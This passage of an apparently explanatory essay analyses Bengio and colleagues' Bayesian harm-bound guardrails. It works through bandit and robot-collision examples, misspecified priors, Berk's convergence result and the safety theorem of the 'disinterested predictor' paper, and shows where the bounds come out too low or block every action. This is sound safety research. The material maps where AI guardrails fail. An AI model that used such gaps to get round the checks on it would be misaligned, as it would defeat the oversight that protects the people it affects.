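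The published set-up explains much of this. $E$ averages about 4.1 over random features and vectors. Average rewards are whole numbers, so only a few explosion probabilities are possible: 1.7% for an arm with average reward 2, 13% for 3, 45% for 4 and 81% for 5. No arm has a risk close to 10%, so a benchmark guardrail with $C = 0.1$ in effect allows only arms with a risk of at most 1.7%. Over 25 pulls, that still adds up to as much as a 35% chance of an explosion.

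Before the first pull, every vector has the same weight, so the cautious hypothesis is the vector with the largest product because it predicts the most danger. Such a vector assigns value to every feature the arm has. The high-posterior set with $\alpha$ below 1/1,024 contains all the vectors at this point and gives the same answer.

| Features the arm has | Cautious bound before the first pull | Posterior average before the first pull |
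|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 81% | 14% |

With $C = 0.1$ the cautious rule allows only arms with at most two features. The typical arm has five, and in about 57% of episodes all ten arms have at least three, so the guardrail ends the episode before the agent pulls any arm. With $C = 0.01$ this would happen in about 90% of episodes. The rule's low death rate is therefore partly due to episodes in which the agent never acts and so never collects the data that might have relaxed the guardrail. The posterior average allows arms with up to four features at $C = 0.1$, and nearly every episode has such an arm.

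The data in this trial of Proposition 3.3 are not i.i.d., and the hypotheses may not be distinct either, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because different vectors may predict the same rewards. For example, if two features occur on exactly the same arms, a vector that gives weight only to the first is indistinguishable from one that gives weight only to the second. In about 5% of episodes, either two features match in this way or some feature occurs on no arm, and subtler cases add to that.

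Both breaches are less serious than they sound. Without the guardrail, the agent would always pull each arm with a probability of at least about 0.07%, so with unlimited pulls the weights would still concentrate on vectors that predict the right rewards. The guardrail prevents this when it keeps blocking an arm. Two vectors that predict the same rewards on every arm also predict the same explosions, because an explosion is just a high reward, so the dangerous case, in which hypotheses agree on the observations but differ on harm, cannot arise here.

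### Bounds that are high on average

Another test in the paper measures how often the set's bound is at least as high as the true harm probability. In it, the agent pulled arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no episodes cut short by explosions.

With equal weights on 1,024 vectors, Proposition 4.5 guarantees a high enough bound with probability at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$. This is 49% for $\alpha = 0.0005$ and negative for any $\alpha$ above about 0.00098, so the proposition guarantees nothing for larger values. The observed frequency was well above the guaranteed one for these values, but any frequency would exceed a negative number.

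Bengio and colleagues also found that a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low for dangerous actions, those with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms.

The first pull shows why. With $\alpha = 1$ the set contains a single vector, and if a random draw breaks the tie, its estimate for an arm with six features averages 3. If the arm's true average reward is 4, the estimate is too low 66% of the time and too high 11% of the time. If the true average is 2, these percentages swap. The estimates are biased towards the middle, so they overstate the risk of safe arms and understate that of risky ones. Data reduce this bias, but an episode has at most 25 pulls. A guardrail is meant to catch risky arms, so how often its bound is high enough across all arms is a poor measure of whether it works.

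These uniform pulls meet the i.i.d. condition of Proposition 3.3 because the policy is fixed, nothing interrupts it, and each pair of arm and reward is an independent draw given the hidden vector. However, the paper reports only the set's bound for these pulls. How soon the cautious hypothesis becomes reliable on such data remains untested.

The bandit is also an easy world in other ways. The hidden vector is always among the hypotheses, and the computer draws it from the agent's own prior. Bengio calls these toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be done exactly, so there is no estimation error to exploit. The agent chooses among the permitted arms by expected reward and does not search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Explosions are frequent enough to occur within 25 pulls, whereas the harms that most need a bound may never have happened.

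## When the true hypothesis has no prior weight

The engineers' list of 1%, 5% and 20% happened to include the robot's true collision rate, 5%. If they had not thought of 5%, leaving it out would have had the same effect as including it with a prior weight of 0. As with the uniform prior, a hypothesis that starts with weight 0 stays at 0 whatever the data are.

A true hypothesis can overcome a tiny prior weight, but not a weight of 0, however much data there is. If the engineers had given the 5% rate a prior weight of one in a million and divided the rest 6 to 1 between the 1% and 20% rates, the 5% rate would have matched the posterior weight of the 1% rate after about 330 runs on average. With a prior weight of $10^{-100}$, it would have taken about 5,600 runs.

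### What the condition does in each proof

Doob's argument multiplies each hypothesis's probability of failure by its prior weight, so it can't rule out even certain failure under a hypothesis with weight 0. In the random walk version for finite classes, the log odds of the true hypothesis start at minus infinity, and no upward drift can make them finite.

The proof of the harm bound twice uses the condition that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. First, the true hypothesis must have more posterior weight than any other hypothesis from some point on. Second, the last step divides by the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which would be 0 without the condition.

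The guarantees for data that need not be i.i.d. also depend on it. Bengio and colleagues follow $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})$, the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight, whose expected value never rises if the truth generates the data. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P\Big(\sup_t W_t \geq \lambda\Big) \leq \frac{W_0}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda\, P(\tau^*)},$$

and $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ yields the result that the truth keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight with probability $1-\delta$. If the prior weight is 0, $W_0$ is infinite and the truth keeps a fraction of nothing. Proposition 4.3 would then divide by zero, and no positive $\alpha$ could satisfy the condition $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$ for the high-posterior set.

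### A fair coin and two biased ones

In Remark B.1, Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true coin is fair, but the prior puts half its weight on each of two coins with opposite biases. If these coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, each head multiplies the posterior odds of the 60% coin against the 40% coin by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds after any number of tosses are therefore 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

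With a fair coin, heads minus tails is a random walk with no drift. After $t$ tosses it is typically about $\sqrt{t}$ from zero, and with probability 1 it passes every positive and every negative level infinitely often. The posterior weight of each biased coin therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Most of the time it is near 0 or 1. After 10,000 tosses, the probability is about 91% that one of the two biased coins has more than 99% of the weight, and which one it is depends on chance.

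A harm bound built on these weights swings too. Suppose an untested action has a 10% probability of causing harm under the 60% coin hypothesis and 1% under the 40% coin hypothesis, while the true probability is 5%. Whenever tails lead by six or more, the 40% coin becomes the cautious hypothesis and the bound is 1%, below the true 5%. The probability of this at toss 10,000 is about 48%. The maximum harm probability over the high-posterior set, with $\alpha$ just under 0.05, is too low at that toss with a probability of about 47%. Neither probability of failure falls with more tosses.

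### Belief gathers on the nearest hypothesis

The coins swing because they are equally far from the truth. Take any two false hypotheses $\tau$ and $\tau'$. Each observation changes the log odds of $\tau$ against $\tau'$ by an amount whose average under the truth is

$$\sum_z p_{\tau^*}(z)\log\frac{p_\tau(z)}{p_{\tau'}(z)} = D(\tau^* \| \tau') - D(\tau^* \| \tau),$$

as long as both relative entropies are finite. The odds therefore drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller relative entropy. Both biased coins have a relative entropy of 0.0204 per toss, so there is no drift at all.

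In a finite class, the law of large numbers implies that the combined posterior weight of the hypotheses nearest the truth tends to 1, provided that at least one relative entropy is finite. If a single hypothesis is nearest, its weight tends to 1, but if several tie, the weight can move among them forever. Statisticians usually credit the general theory to Robert Berk, who published it in 1966.

Bengio and colleagues remark that their Proposition 3.1 can be adapted to the case where the truth is not in the class. They replace the truth with the set of hypotheses of minimum relative entropy and claim, without proof, that the posterior weight of this set tends to 1. The claim is right for finite classes, but it needs further conditions for the infinite classes that the proposition also covers.

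The class may have no hypothesis nearest to the truth. For example, if it contains every rational collision rate and the true rate is the irrational number $1/\sqrt{500}$, about 4.47%, then for any rate in the class, another is closer to the true rate. This failure is mild because the posterior weight still gathers around the true rate.

A more serious case combines the fair coin with the endless rows of tosses from the discussion of speed. Every toss is fair, but the prior gives that hypothesis no weight. Half the prior weight is on a hypothesis $Q$, under which the first toss of each row lands heads 60% of the time and the others are fair. The other half is on rivals numbered $k = 2, 3, 4, \dots$, with weights proportional to $1/(k \log^2 k)$. Under rival $k$, toss $k$ of each row is always heads and the rest are fair. The relative entropy of $Q$ is 0.0204 per row, while that of every rival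 is infinite because toss $k$ sometimes lands tails. So $Q$ is the nearest hypothesis, and its posterior weight should tend to 1.

The posterior weight of $Q$ tends to 0 with probability 1. The odds of $Q$ against a model with only fair tosses shrink like $e^{-0.0204t}$, while the rivals' combined odds, as before, shrink only like $1/t$. If half the tosses land heads, the rivals' combined weight equals that of $Q$ after about 300 rows, and $Q$ has about two millionths of the weight after 1,000. The rivals together outweigh $Q$ because their average prediction is closer to the truth than that of $Q$, although each of them is much further away. If the rivals' weights instead halved from each $k$ to the next, the posterior would concentrate on $Q$.

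### The robot without its true rate

None of these complications arises if the engineers' class has only the 1% and 20% rates. Removing the 5% rate from the original prior leaves odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the 1% rate. The relative entropy from the true 5% rate is 0.0413 for the 1% rate and 0.0939 for the 20% rate, so the log odds in favour of the 1% rate rise by 0.0526 per run on average. After 400 runs with 20 collisions, the odds are about 8 billion to 1 in favour of the 1% rate, which is a fifth of the true rate.

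The cautious hypothesis is the 20% rate before the first run, but it switches to the 1% rate after only six clean runs. With 5% in the class, the bound took 23 clean runs to fall that far, and later collisions raised it again permanently. Here a collision raises it only temporarily, because each collision offsets about 14 clean runs and the robot averages 19 clean runs per collision. More data make the error more likely, with the probability of a 1% bound rising from about 93% after 400 runs to above 99.9% after 2,000. Using the high-posterior set or the posterior average doesn't help, because the set ends up containing only the 1% rate and the average tends to 1%.

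If, from some point on, the nearest hypothesis has more posterior weight than any other, the proof of the harm bound still works with that hypothesis in place of the true one. The cautious hypothesis then has a harm probability at least as high as that of the nearest hypothesis. For the robot, this means only that the bound is at least 1%, which is correct but useless because the guarantee no longer involves the true harm probability.

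The bound can be too low or too high. The two rates fit the data equally well on average when the true rate is about 6.6%. Below that the posterior settles on 1%, and above it on 20%. A robot that collides on 6.5% of its runs would get a bound of 1%, and one that collides on 7% would get 20%.

The size of the error depends on the hypothesis class. If the engineers' list had contained 4.9% instead of 5%, the posterior would have settled on 4.9% and the bound would have been 0.1 percentage points too low, which is negligible. For a collision rate that the log records directly, a close approximation to the truth is enough.

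The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy may not be good enough for rare events, because relative entropy weights each error by how often the relevant situation occurs. Suppose a robot passes a glass door on one run in 10,000 and collides there half the time, while its collision rate on all other runs is 5%. The first hypothesis has the 5% right but puts the risk at the door at 1%. The second has the door right but puts the rate on other runs at 4.5%. Their relative entropies are about 0.00016 and 0.00028 per run, so the posterior concentrates on the first hypothesis, which gives a bound of 1% at the door when the true risk is 50%. Starting from even odds, it takes about 38,000 runs on average to reach 100 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and the robot passes the door about four times in those runs.

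### Whether anyone can check the condition

Bengio and colleagues motivate their bound by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The argument depends on someone having assured the committee that one of its members is right.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft from 2026, accepts the theorems but asks how anyone could establish that they apply. (LessWrong, a discussion forum, automatically rejected the draft under its ban on text written or edited with language models, so it has had no evident review.) One would have to verify that the class contains a theory that models the world correctly, at the level of detail that matters for harm. The author argues that, in an open-ended domain, this is the same as verifying that the system's world model is adequate. But people lacked an adequate world model in the first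 place, and the harm bound was supposed to let them manage without knowing whether they had one. The author calls the condition and the guarantee "co-circular", and presents this as a statement of what the research still needs, not as a refutation.

The objection is right that no finite amount of data can prove that the class contains the truth. But the author goes too far in claiming that the guarantee has no approximate fallback when this condition fails. The 4.9% example provides one, although the glass door example shows that it may be of little use where the harm is rare.

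Engineers can also use data to show that a class doesn't contain the truth, even without a better world model. They can check how well the favored hypothesis fits the data, which the posterior doesn't show because it only gives the hypotheses' probabilities relative to one another. If the collision rate were 1%, the probability of 20 or more collisions in 400 runs would be below one in 100 million. An engineer who did this calculation would reject both hypotheses, despite posterior odds of 8 billion to 1 between them. For this robot, the engineers can fix the problem by spreading the prior over all rates from 0 to 1.

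Such checks work only for events that the log records and someone thinks to examine. In the glass door example, an engineer who compared only the total number of collisions with the prediction would find an excellent fit. If the hypotheses also differ on injuries that the log omits, no check of the log can expose the mistake. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to rare and unrecorded harm, which is where a guardrail can help most.

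### A prior over all programs

Bengio anticipated part of this in 2024 with a prior based on description length. It covers computer programs of any size, which can represent every computable function. This class is countable and leaves out very little, so the engineers would not have to think of 5% themselves. Nobody would need to verify the world model in advance, because every world model that a program can express would have some weight from the start.

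Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so a true hypothesis that takes longer to describe also takes more data to catch up with a simpler rival. If the two are as far apart as a true rate of 5% and a rival rate of 1%, making up for one bit takes about 17 runs, and making up for 1,000 bits takes about 17,000. It takes far more if the evidence arrives slowly, as it does with rare harm.

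Bengio is confident that the class includes a correct explanation, "at least one conceivable by a human", and he describes the correct hypothesis as the best that a person could form by combining pieces of existing theories. If that hypothesis is only an approximation, the theorems don't apply to it. He also assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently wrong, and he concedes that the posterior over an infinite space of hypotheses may be intractable.

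Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge this condition. They list "partial specification of theories" as an open problem because a theory of everything in the data would usually be too large to compute with. They point out that people can, without a complete model of the world, come up with cautious explanations of what could go wrong. Bounds that need only partial explanations of this kind could remove the need to give positive weight to one model that is right about everything.

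They don't say how such a bound would work. One obvious difficulty is that, to change the weights, Bayes' rule needs the probability each hypothesis assigns to each possible log. "The brakes are worn, so stopping takes longer" is a useful thought about the robot, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. A theory of partial hypotheses would have to explain how data count for or against a hypothesis that doesn't assign probabilities to most logs.

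### Safety measured against the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues use causal models as hypotheses. These are programs that compute the truth value of each statement about the world from other statements and random noise. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution, $P^*$. One of their requirements is that the class contain at least one correct model. Since their prior gives every model positive weight, this requirement ensures that the truth has positive weight. To support it, they cite the expressiveness of natural language, mathematics and code of unlimited length.

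They also require *informative data*. As the dataset grows, its information about which model is right must approach the information in everything that anyone could in principle observe. Each future variable must also share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that what is learned about the past carries over. This requirement partly replaces the assumption of independent, identically distributed draws, which they do not need.

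The result for unlimited data is weaker than Proposition 3.1. The paper shows that $P_n$, the posterior after $n$ observations, converges to $P_\infty$, the posterior given the whole infinite dataset, with probability 1 under the true distribution. Doob's argument gives this convergence because a correct model has positive prior weight. But $P_\infty$ need not equal $P^*$. Bengio and colleagues note that some causal models are indistinguishable, such as one that derives an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms and one that does the reverse. In the robot's case, two hypotheses that agree on collisions but differ on unlogged injuries would both keep their weight in $P_\infty$.

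The argument that the trained predictor will be accurate needs these two requirements, but the safety theorem does not. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of some harmful event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that gives no predictions. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the second is a cap on the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

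Bengio and colleagues calculate the log odds of harm in this definition under $P_n$, not under $P^*$. The paper's one limit result for safety is also relative to $P_n$. As training continues on a fixed dataset, the predictor approaches $P_n$, and the risk of the guarded system approaches that of a guardrail built on the exact posterior. They assume that the latter risk is acceptable, again as judged by $P_n$.

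The theorem holds whether or not the class contains the true hypothesis, because it doesn't refer to the true hypothesis. If the engineers' class lacks the true 5% rate, $P_n$ puts the collision risk at 1% after 400 runs. A predictor that answers 1% matches its training target, and if the designers accept a risk of 1%, it counts as safe even though the robot hits something on 5% of runs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that $P_n$ can be mistaken if the model class, the data or the prior is poor, and that whether it captures the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". Their safety theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor that departs from the posterior in a coordinated way that allows harm.

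### Hypotheses that the computation misses

A computer that approximates the posterior can miss the true hypothesis even if the prior includes it. If a neural network has never generated the 5% rate as a hypothesis, its estimates after 400 runs will be those of the class without that rate, although the exact posterior would put almost all its weight there. Bengio explains that this is hard to notice because the natural test is to sample hypotheses from the network and compare them with the data, and the network almost never samples a hypothesis to which it gives almost no probability. He suggests also drawing hypotheses from a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. Once the missing hypothesis has been generated, comparing it with the data reveals the error, and training can correct it. He expects a network that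 covers the literature to miss only theories that people have also missed.
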